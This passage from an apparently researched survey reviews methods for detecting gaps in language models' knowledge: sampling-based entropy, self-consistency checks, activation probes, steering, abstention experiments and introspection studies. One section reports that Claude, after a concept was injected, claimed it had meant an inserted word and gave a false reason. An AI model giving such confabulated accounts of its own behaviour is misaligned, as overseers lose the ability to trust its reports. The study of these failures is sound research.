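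Tan and colleagues' figure is more relevant to catching an error before acting, because any disagreement between the two models serves as a warning. But the figure comes from a single pair of models, and the second was five times as large as the first. An agent that can consult a much better model might as well use that model's answer.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that using agreement between models to select correct reasoning can work better than using models trained to grade each step. It also defines a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers cannot detect those cases, however many models take part.

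### The price of sampling

Semantic entropy typically takes 5 to 20 samples per question, according to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which calls the delay unacceptable for interactive agents. Comparing the answers takes further computation. Passages in the SelfCheckGPT test had about eight sentences each, so checking one against 20 samples took about 160 yes-or-no questions.

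A few samples may be enough. The correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when it used four samples instead of 20. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes drawing samples one at a time and stopping when the estimate of semantic entropy is precise enough, so that easy questions need fewer. Some researchers train probes to estimate semantic entropy from the network's activations without sampling, though even a perfect estimate would be zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

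Small samples miss some meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers a model whose second most common answer is half as likely as the first, its third a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five possible answers, the rarest has a probability of about 8.8%, and ten samples will miss it about 40% of the time. Missing it matters little for a warning, which requires only some disagreement, but it makes the measured entropy too low.

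Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what else the agent could do. In the earlier example with 1,000 premises, an imperfect check reduced the total from 1,000 units to about 416, counting each lookup as one unit and the check as zero. That saves about 0.58 units per premise, so drawing ten samples per premise is worthwhile only if each sample uses less than about 6% of the resources of a lookup. A one-line answer from a small model could easily meet that limit if the lookup is a search through long documents. If the agent can settle the question by reading one short file, it should do that instead.

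Developers have started to build these measures into agents. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a coordinating program that computes semantic entropy from sampled replies. According to the paper, the results depend heavily on how the program groups answers and sets the threshold.

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses the probabilities an agent gives to its possible next actions, which avoids repeated sampling. The agent can call any of 16 tools or reply to the user, so the entropy of these probabilities is at most ln 17, about 2.83. Entropy is zero even when the agent gives all the probability to changing the wrong record, so the researchers also track the combined probability of the two tools that re-read the current state. A fall in this probability means the agent has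 become less likely to check before it acts. This measures control more directly than entropy does, but it shows only whether the agent is likely to check, not whether it needs to.

### Concepts a model can define but not apply

Repeating a question does little to reveal incoherent knowledge, because a model like the one in the leap-year example will state the rule correctly every time.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why exams work on people. Nobody can test every use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for the definition exposes the mistake. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual human misunderstandings. If a model misunderstands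 concepts in other ways, it can pass the same exam and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages of legend, which were only facades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model had to define a concept, decide whether examples fitted it, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them.

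The 0.55 is twice the actual error rate, so the models misclassified about 27% of examples. The researchers doubled the rate to make 1 stand for chance, since a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said the words didn't rhyme. A harness that ran this check before using the poem would have caught the mistake.

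A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions without being able to use them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any people. This is a serious objection to their claim that no human would make this combination of errors. It matters less for detecting gaps, because the models' definitions and applications conflict whether or not people's do. The post also argues that doubling the error rate inflates the results. That is reasonable for classification, but the post's corrected table wrongly halves the figures for writing and editing too.

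Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. Writing a line that fits a rhyme scheme takes skill with sounds, so a model can fail at it and still have a coherent idea of the scheme. The failure rates therefore probably overstate how much of the models' knowledge was incoherent. They are also weak evidence about current models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2026.

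In one of the paper's follow-up analyses, the researchers credited a model with understanding a concept only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept. They then checked whether it got ten further questions right. Adding the classification requirement improved the results only modestly, so a short quiz before an agent relies on a concept would have been weak protection with these models.

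### Letting a model judge its own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that, unlike comparing definitions with applications, doesn't require someone who knows the right answers. A model writes either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate query whether the text is an example. The incoherence score is the rate of mismatches between the two, again doubled so that 1 stands for chance. Researchers have called agreement between what a model writes and how it later judges it "generator-validator consistency", the subject of a 2023 paper by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues.

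Mancoridis and colleagues report incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64. By model, o3-mini had the lowest score, 0.03, and GPT-4o had the highest, 0.64. This means o3-mini contradicted itself on about 1.5% of its own examples and GPT-4o on about 32%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. If that pattern has continued, current reasoning models should do well on this test.

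A model can get a low score and still have the concept wrong. DeepSeek-R1's judgments of its own examples were almost always consistent, but it misclassified about 23% of the examples that researchers supplied. It may have consistently applied a wrong version of some concepts.

In a harder version, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its answers. The researchers also had it write some slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. Averaged over nine models, about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones (0.62 after doubling). On the doubled scale, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 0.66 compared with 0.46. Some of these mismatches may come from models failing to write a wrong answer when told to, which isn't the same as misunderstanding the concept.

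A mismatch between a model's answers reveals little about which one is wrong, as one of the paper's examples shows. Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that they would be third cousins. It then rejected this answer when grading it. The two people share great-great-grandparents, so the answer was right, and a system that relied on the second judgment would have replaced it with a wrong one.

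Other researchers have found that models are better at producing content than at answering questions about it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't correctly answer questions about AI-generated text and images. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI points out that people normally understand something before they can produce it. If generating and judging are partly separate skills in a model, neither is necessarily more accurate.

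### Answers that can't all be true

Logic and arithmetic can expose contradictions between answers that are each consistent on their own. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities have to add up to 1. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) applied this rule to forecasts from systems in which separate components each estimate one outcome. For three possible ranges of the US 10-year Treasury yield at the end of 2026, the components gave 0.30, 0.42 and 0.42, which add up to about 1.14. For four ranges of stock market returns, the total was 0.86.

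Suppose the system treats its contradictory probabilities as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome happens. It would pay $1.14 for all three Treasury tickets and get back exactly $1, losing 14 cents whatever the yield turns out to be. Subtracting about 0.046 from each estimate makes the total 1, but this assumes all three are equally at fault, and one might be far too high while the other two are correct. Since the estimates come from separate components, the system as a whole may contradict itself even if no single component does.

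With all these checks, if a question has one correct answer and a model gives two that conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The most common answer is a sensible guess, but it can still be wrong, as the vote on Colombian law showed.

Agreement among a model's answers can be good evidence that they are right, though it isn't proof. Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its repeated answers are unanimous on 60% of the questions it gets right and 12% of those it gets wrong. Of the 480 unanimous answers, 30 are wrong, so unanimity raises the chance of being right from 75% to about 94%. By the earlier decision rule, that is enough to act on when a mistake is 10 times as bad as a lookup, but not when it is 100 times as bad. If the model is instead unanimous on 40% of the questions it gets wrong, the chance of being right falls to 82%, and the agent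 should look the fact up in both cases. An agent usually doesn't know how often its model is unanimous when wrong.

### Which faults a check can catch before an act

An agent can run any of these checks before it acts, because they compare drafts and answers and not the results of actions. What they can find depends on the fault in the premise:

| Fault | Check | Likely result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
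| The model is guessing a rare fact | Ask 5 to 20 times and compare meanings | The answers vary, which gives a warning | 5 to 20 answers, plus the comparisons |
| The model has learned something false | Ask 5 to 20 times and compare meanings | The answers agree, so there is no warning | The same |
| The model has learned something false | Ask a different model | A warning, unless the other model shares the error | At least one answer from another model |
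| The model states a rule correctly but misapplies it | Ask it to judge its own application in a separate query | A warning if the two conflict | At least one extra query for each use |
| Several estimates contradict one another | Test whether they can all be true | A certain contradiction, but no culprit | One query for each estimate, plus some arithmetic |

Somebody still has to decide which premises to test and how to word the questions. If the harness samples each premise ten times, a plan with ten premises needs 100 answers. The harness also has to find the premises first, and the plan may not state them. In the Pokémon game, the assumption that TEA existed was probably implicit in every step of the search.

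The wording of a question can determine whether comparing answers reveals the error. If the model had confused the original game with its remakes, it might have answered yes all ten times to "Does this game contain an item called TEA?" It might also have given the same location all ten times when asked "Where is the TEA?", since the item does have a location in the remakes. Comparing the answers wouldn't have helped in either case, but checking a list of the original game's items would have settled the question.

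## Signals of missing knowledge inside the network

All the checks described so far work on a model's text. Anyone with the model's weights can also examine the numbers the network computes while producing that text, and some of those numbers differ between things the model knows and things it doesn't.

As the network processes a token, it passes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, through dozens of layers, and each layer adds something to it. These numbers are the model's activations. Researchers mostly use three tools on them:

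- A probe, the simple classifier described earlier, can work by averaging the activations over questions the model got right and over questions it got wrong, and then measuring how far a new question lies in the direction from one average to the other.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognize.
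- Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behavior changes.

Probes and features show only a correlation, because the rest of the network may not use the information they pick up. Steering tests whether that information affects the model's behavior.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They found some features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, and others that were active on unknown names but not known ones. The best features worked for all four types of name. "Michael Jordan" activated the feature for known names, while the misspelling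 "Michael Joordan" and a film called "20 Angry Men" activated the one for unknown names.

Steering showed that these features affect what the model does. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question about unknown names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the network's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. Because the pushes were about twice the size of the activations themselves, the researchers compared them with equally strong pushes along ten random features. Steering had similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

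The features came from the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. So pretraining produced the warning signal, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusals.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a related circuit in one of the company's Claude models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) discusses this work alongside the Gemma results. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a default pathway leads the model to say it can't answer, and a signal for known entities switches that pathway off. The circuit misfires on names that are familiar but poorly known. If a name appears in hundreds of lists of conference speakers but in only one biography, the model may recognize it and stop declining to answer, even when asked for a birth date it doesn't know.

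### Recognizing a name without having the facts

Brzezinka measured how much recognition and knowledge can differ, using four sizes of the Polish model Bielik. Each model was asked in Polish who a person was, or what a city was, and told to answer in one sentence. The questions covered athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented examples of each.

The main signal needs no training. It measures how concentrated the activity is within a layer. If pᵢ is unit i's share of the total squared activity, the measure is

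Σ pᵢ²

This measure is 1 if a single unit accounts for all the activity and 1/n if n units share it equally. Brzezinka tried it and a related entropy across layers, and the best combination of measure and layer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Picking the best layer inflates such figures, but the same procedure with shuffled labels rarely gave more than about 0.71. The signal also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or more, so it isn't just a reaction to odd spelling.

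| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes described correctly five times out of five (strict grading) | The same (lenient grading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separated the famous names almost perfectly, but its answers about them were mostly wrong. Typically it identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. (The strict grading also failed some answers that a length limit had cut off, so the lenient column is probably fairer.)

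It was much harder to tell from the activations which famous athletes a model would get wrong. A probe reached 0.93 for the largest model, but that model got only nine of them wrong. The smallest model offered the most evenly balanced comparison, and there a probe reached only 0.58, worse than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy succeeds here where the concentration measures fail, because it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. But those figures cover all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones. Nearly all the answers about those were presumably wrong, so recognizing unfamiliar names would have been enough to score well.

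The Bielik models made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, most of them about obscure or invented people, they declined twice and hedged once. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation. With the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B declined all five times it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, compared with 7 of the 42 famous ones. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models.

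*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) checked models' familiarity with names against their training data, using Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. In a sample, a typical real name appeared in that text at least 112 times, and a typical made-up name at most twice. Probes on the last token of a name separated real names from made-up ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters.

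The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how cooperative speakers balance being informative against being truthful. Someone who doesn't know where in Australia a cyclist was born can still say "in Australia". The Pythia models rarely did this. They named a specific place for both real and made-up people, and the larger models gave a wrong specific answer a higher probability than a correct vague one. Other probes could predict whether an upcoming answer would be specific or vague, so the activations contained both pieces of information, but the models didn't combine them.

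This failure isn't surprising, because Pythia models have had no post-training and the text they imitate is usually specific. It is evidence that pretraining alone can produce the warning signal without making a model cautious. Models with post-training may behave differently.

An agent could use a familiarity signal to decide what to look up with very little computation, since the signal takes one pass through the network and no extra samples. It would catch names that rarely appeared in the model's training data, but probably not false beliefs about familiar names, such as TEA in Pokémon.

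### Predicting an error before the answer

Recognizing a name is only part of answering a question about it. Question-only probes therefore use the activations at the end of the whole question to predict whether the model's answer will be right. P(IK), the prediction that Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to make, has the same aim.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compares probes at different points in the text. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC at the end of the question ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across ten datasets. Waiting for the answer helped, but by very different amounts:

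| Where the probe reads | Trivia | Movies | Math | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Before the model began to answer, the probe's lead over chance was already about four fifths of its eventual size on trivia and about half on math. This makes sense because whether the model can recall a fact is largely settled once it has read the question, whereas a calculation can still go wrong.

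A probe might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing probes on six open models with classifiers that saw only the text of the question. On trivia, the kind of question both had trained on, the best text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe, so the activations added nothing. On new kinds of factual question, the probe clearly beat both the text-only classifiers and the models' stated confidence. Its AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 0.05 to 0.18 on which country a city is in, 0.10 to 0.22 on birth years, and 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic gold medals. So the activations do contain information about what the particular model can answer, and that information carries over from one kind of fact to another.

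The probe also needed little training data. About 160 questions with known answers gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know" unprompted, mostly on questions with low probe scores.

On word problems in grade-school math, however, the same probes did little better than chance. Other researchers have found similar limits. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, worked with trivia, a medical exam and grade-school math. When they trained and tested ordinary probes on the same dataset, using two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78. They then trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third:

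| Dataset left out of training | Ordinary probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Medical exam | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Math | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The improved probe adds a few trained vectors to the model's input. On familiar data it did better than the ordinary probe, even when it predicted before the model answered and the ordinary probe predicted afterwards. On unfamiliar data both were close to useless. The figures for familiar and unfamiliar data come from different models, so the size of the drop is approximate.

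Two more studies fit this pattern. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes on a reasoning model transferred between math datasets but not reliably from logic to math. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined whether activations reveal that a question is unanswerable, which is a task gap. On familiar data, probes were right about 90% of the time and the best single features about 80%, but results on new data varied widely.

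So there is little evidence for one general direction that represents "the model can't answer this". A developer adding such a probe to an agent's harness would need to train and test it on the kinds of questions the agent gets in practice.

Some published figures are much higher, but they come from tests on answers the model did not write. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for probes that judged a model's activations after it had read answers supplied by the benchmark, half of them false. This shows that a model's activations differ between true and false statements written by others. A model's own errors are likely to be harder to detect, since they are the falsehoods it found most plausible.

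All these probes need training questions with known answers. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, do not, because they learn to predict how much a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning. The developer samples answers only to train the probe, and afterwards each question takes a single pass through the model.

A semantic entropy probe should perform about as well as the measure it is trained to predict. When Brzezinka computed semantic entropy from five samples, it separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below the scores of the simple concentration measures. These probes are therefore a poor choice for spotting unfamiliar names, though they may be more useful for detecting arbitrary errors about familiar ones.

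### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They examined the questions on which the model scored some other word above the first token of the correct answer. For these failures, they tried three ways of decoding the correct token from the middle layers. They counted the token as readable if it outscored a set of up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same kind.

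The simplest decoder could read the correct token in 23–42% of failures, a corrected version in 33–43%, and a trained probe in 27–31%. A probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15%, so some of these cases are chance. The three methods disagreed about which failures were readable, and only 10–16% were readable by all three.

The researchers then edited the network's final activations to raise the support for the correct token to the level typical when the model answered correctly. This made the correct token the top-ranked one in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random edit of the same size. But the full answer was right in only 31–38% of failures. For example, a model can correctly produce "John" and still get the rest of the person's name wrong.

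(These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. The earlier one processed the final activations twice, which distorted several numbers and led to a claim about differences between model families that Ruscio and Thompson have since replaced.)

The edit can't repair errors in practice, because someone has to know the right answer to make it. Its high success rate also doesn't show that the models already had the answer, because the edit worked even on failures where the correct token wasn't readable. In matched comparisons, it worked slightly better on those failures.

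Changing the prompt gives better evidence that some of the facts were present. Each model answered 18 to 45 questions correctly with one set of instructions and formatting but not with another. Copying activations from the successful version into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, made the correct token the top prediction in 56–89% of cases in these small samples, compared with 0–12% when the activations came from a different question.

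A model can therefore have a fact but fail to produce it because of how the question was worded. An agent might recover such a fact with little effort by asking again with a different prompt. Reading the middle layers wouldn't help the agent much, because testing whether an answer is readable there requires knowing which answer to look for.

### Do models use their own confidence?

Most of these studies look for a signal, but Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use one when they decide to abstain. Their experiment used the 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA and had four phases.

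The token probabilities and confidence ratings described earlier came from the first phase, and the researchers rescaled the token probabilities to calibrate them. The models couldn't abstain in this phase, so neither measure resulted from a decision to abstain. In the second phase, the researchers gave the models the same questions with a fifth option for not answering.

| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Abstained | Share of phase 2 answers that were right |
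|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57% |

(The last column is calculated from the two columns for right and wrong answers in phase 2. The paper itself prints slightly higher figures for Qwen and Gemma.)

The researchers then fitted a curve in which the chance of abstaining depends on C, the rescaled probability of the option chosen in phase 1:

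chance of abstaining = 1/(1 + e^(bC − a))

The model has a one-half chance of abstaining when its confidence C equals a/b, which serves as its implicit threshold. The reported thresholds are 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. The exact figure for GPT-4o is doubtful, since the coefficients printed for a curve that uses confidence alone (a = 2.75, b = 4.87) give 56%. The threshold is also soft. With b at about 5, a model abstains 62% of the time when its confidence is ten points below the threshold, and still abstains 38% of the time when it is ten points above.

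Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions with a standardized effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia, or question wording. The control for wording was rather weak, because it used ten numbers that captured only 23% of the variation between questions, but wording is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

The models used their confidence to decide when to abstain, but they still chose poorly. If we assume that their phase 1 answers are the ones they would have given in phase 2, GPT-4o avoided 63% of its errors by abstaining but also gave up 53% of its correct answers. As a yes-or-no signal, its abstention has an AUROC of only 0.55, and the other three models score between 0.53 and 0.57. The confidence scores were much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o on a separate set of questions, so this looks more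 like a failure of control than of monitoring. It is unclear how much information the models failed to use, because the paper gives Gemma's confidence AUROC as 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another.

The third phase was a steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the only one of the four models whose activations the researchers used. They chose 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions that the model had answered correctly, and computed a steering direction by subtracting its average activations on the low-confidence questions from those on the high-confidence ones. Adding or subtracting this direction on 500 other questions moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, compared with about 28% without steering. The changes were at most 6% of the size of the activations, much smaller than in the Gemma 2 experiments. In a statistical analysis, a shift in the model's confidence accounted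 for 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the facts. To choose the 50 questions, the researchers ranked them by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction had a tendency to answer or abstain built into it. The "shift in confidence" also includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome the shift is supposed to explain.

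Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions when steered towards abstaining, and got 59.2% of those right. When steered towards answering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The additional answers must have been right about 51% of the time, so the steering direction only weakly separated what Gemma knew from what it didn't.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage, and otherwise to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. This is close to the escalation an agent needs. All four models chose that option more often as the threshold rose, and less often on questions where their confidence in phase 1 had been high. For GPT-4o, the two effects were about equally strong.

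None of the models followed the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o was as likely to ask for advice as to answer at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at about 54% and DeepSeek at 76%. Raising the threshold by ten points made GPT-4o's answers only about one percentage point more accurate. Gemma hardly ever asked for advice under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most requests at the highest threshold.

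Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes predicted the model's token probabilities and its stated confidence, but did poorly at predicting whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59). Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost nothing about either kind of confidence. The model's confidence must have formed as it compared the four options, but an agent planning a task usually has no such list.

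The prompt in the second phase also invited models to abstain. It told them that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Models may therefore have abstained on some questions because they judged them faulty, which would be a mistaken report of a task gap. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis, so their finding that confidence guided abstention in every model covers only models that were willing to abstain.

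## Whether these signals amount to introspection

When a model gives itself a low chance of knowing a fact, it may be responding to its own internal state, such as how weakly it favored any one answer, or only to how hard the question sounds. Someone who had never used the model could make the second kind of estimate.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the difference with the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, but everyone else has to infer it from outward signs. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a model's report about itself must meet to count as introspection:

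- Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess", and not just from the representations the model uses to do the task.

A report can meet the first condition without the second. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could be very accurate without representing the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation, so most of the experiments test privileged access.

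### Models that predict their own behavior

If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own behavior better than another model can, even one trained on examples of that behavior. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions such as what the second character of the model's reply to a given prompt would be, which the model had to answer without writing the reply first. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, trained a second model on the same kind of examples about the first, and then tested how well both predicted the first model's behavior on new tasks.

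Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behavior 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

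The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 replies from a Claude model, without including any questions about how GPT-4o would behave. After this training, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorized facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the reply internally and then reading off its second character. That would give a model privileged access without any second-order computation. It would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also lost its advantage in predicting whether it would be swayed by hints or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o's predictions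 about Llama were right 76.5% of the time.

Another explanation is that models predict similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for similarity and found no sign of introspection in models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

Self-simulation would be of limited use for finding knowledge gaps. A model can use it to predict its answer, but whether that answer is true depends on the world. The model would have to go by how strongly it favored the answer, and it may strongly favor a false one.

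### Predicting which answers will be right

Two groups of researchers have applied the same comparison to knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. Both models saw only the question. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, which the researchers take as evidence that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked about as well, and the result is weak evidence about whether models have such knowledge.

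Their other results are better evidence that predicting errors is largely a general skill. A small Qwen model that could also see the answers predicted Llama 3.1 8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.89 when trained on the records of eight models, and 0.86 when trained only on Llama's.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. Probes were trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's on the same question. Over whole datasets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to the other's.

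The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations now did better, by an average of about 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would be expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

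This is the most direct evidence that a model's activations contain private information about gaps in its knowledge, but it is limited. The probes on the model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, even at the best layer, as inferred from the published figures. The comparison also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because if that probe has learned signs of the other model's success, they push its predictions in the wrong direction on these questions.

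### Injecting a concept into the network

These comparisons leave open whether a model can report its internal state in words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this in Anthropic's Claude models by changing their activations and asking whether they noticed. The method is called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations when it is about to discuss a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that represents bread.
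2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials. Add the direction to its activations while it answers.
3. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before it mentions the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Used as a yes-or-no warning, its reports have an AUROC of about 0.60, because the model raised no false alarms but missed most injections. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean was calm.

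A related experiment is closer to what people ask agents after an accident. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if the model had said it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread before that point, the model more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. So the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was false.

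*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects that a concept has been injected. In layers soon after the injection, some features respond to unusual activity in many directions. They suppress features in later layers that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the injected concept relies mostly on other parts of the network. This mechanism resembles the known-entity circuit, in which a signal switches off a default refusal.

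This ability comes from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not one had occurred. In another open model, OLMo, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on good answers alone. Post-training also seems to suppress some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

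### Could the input explain it?

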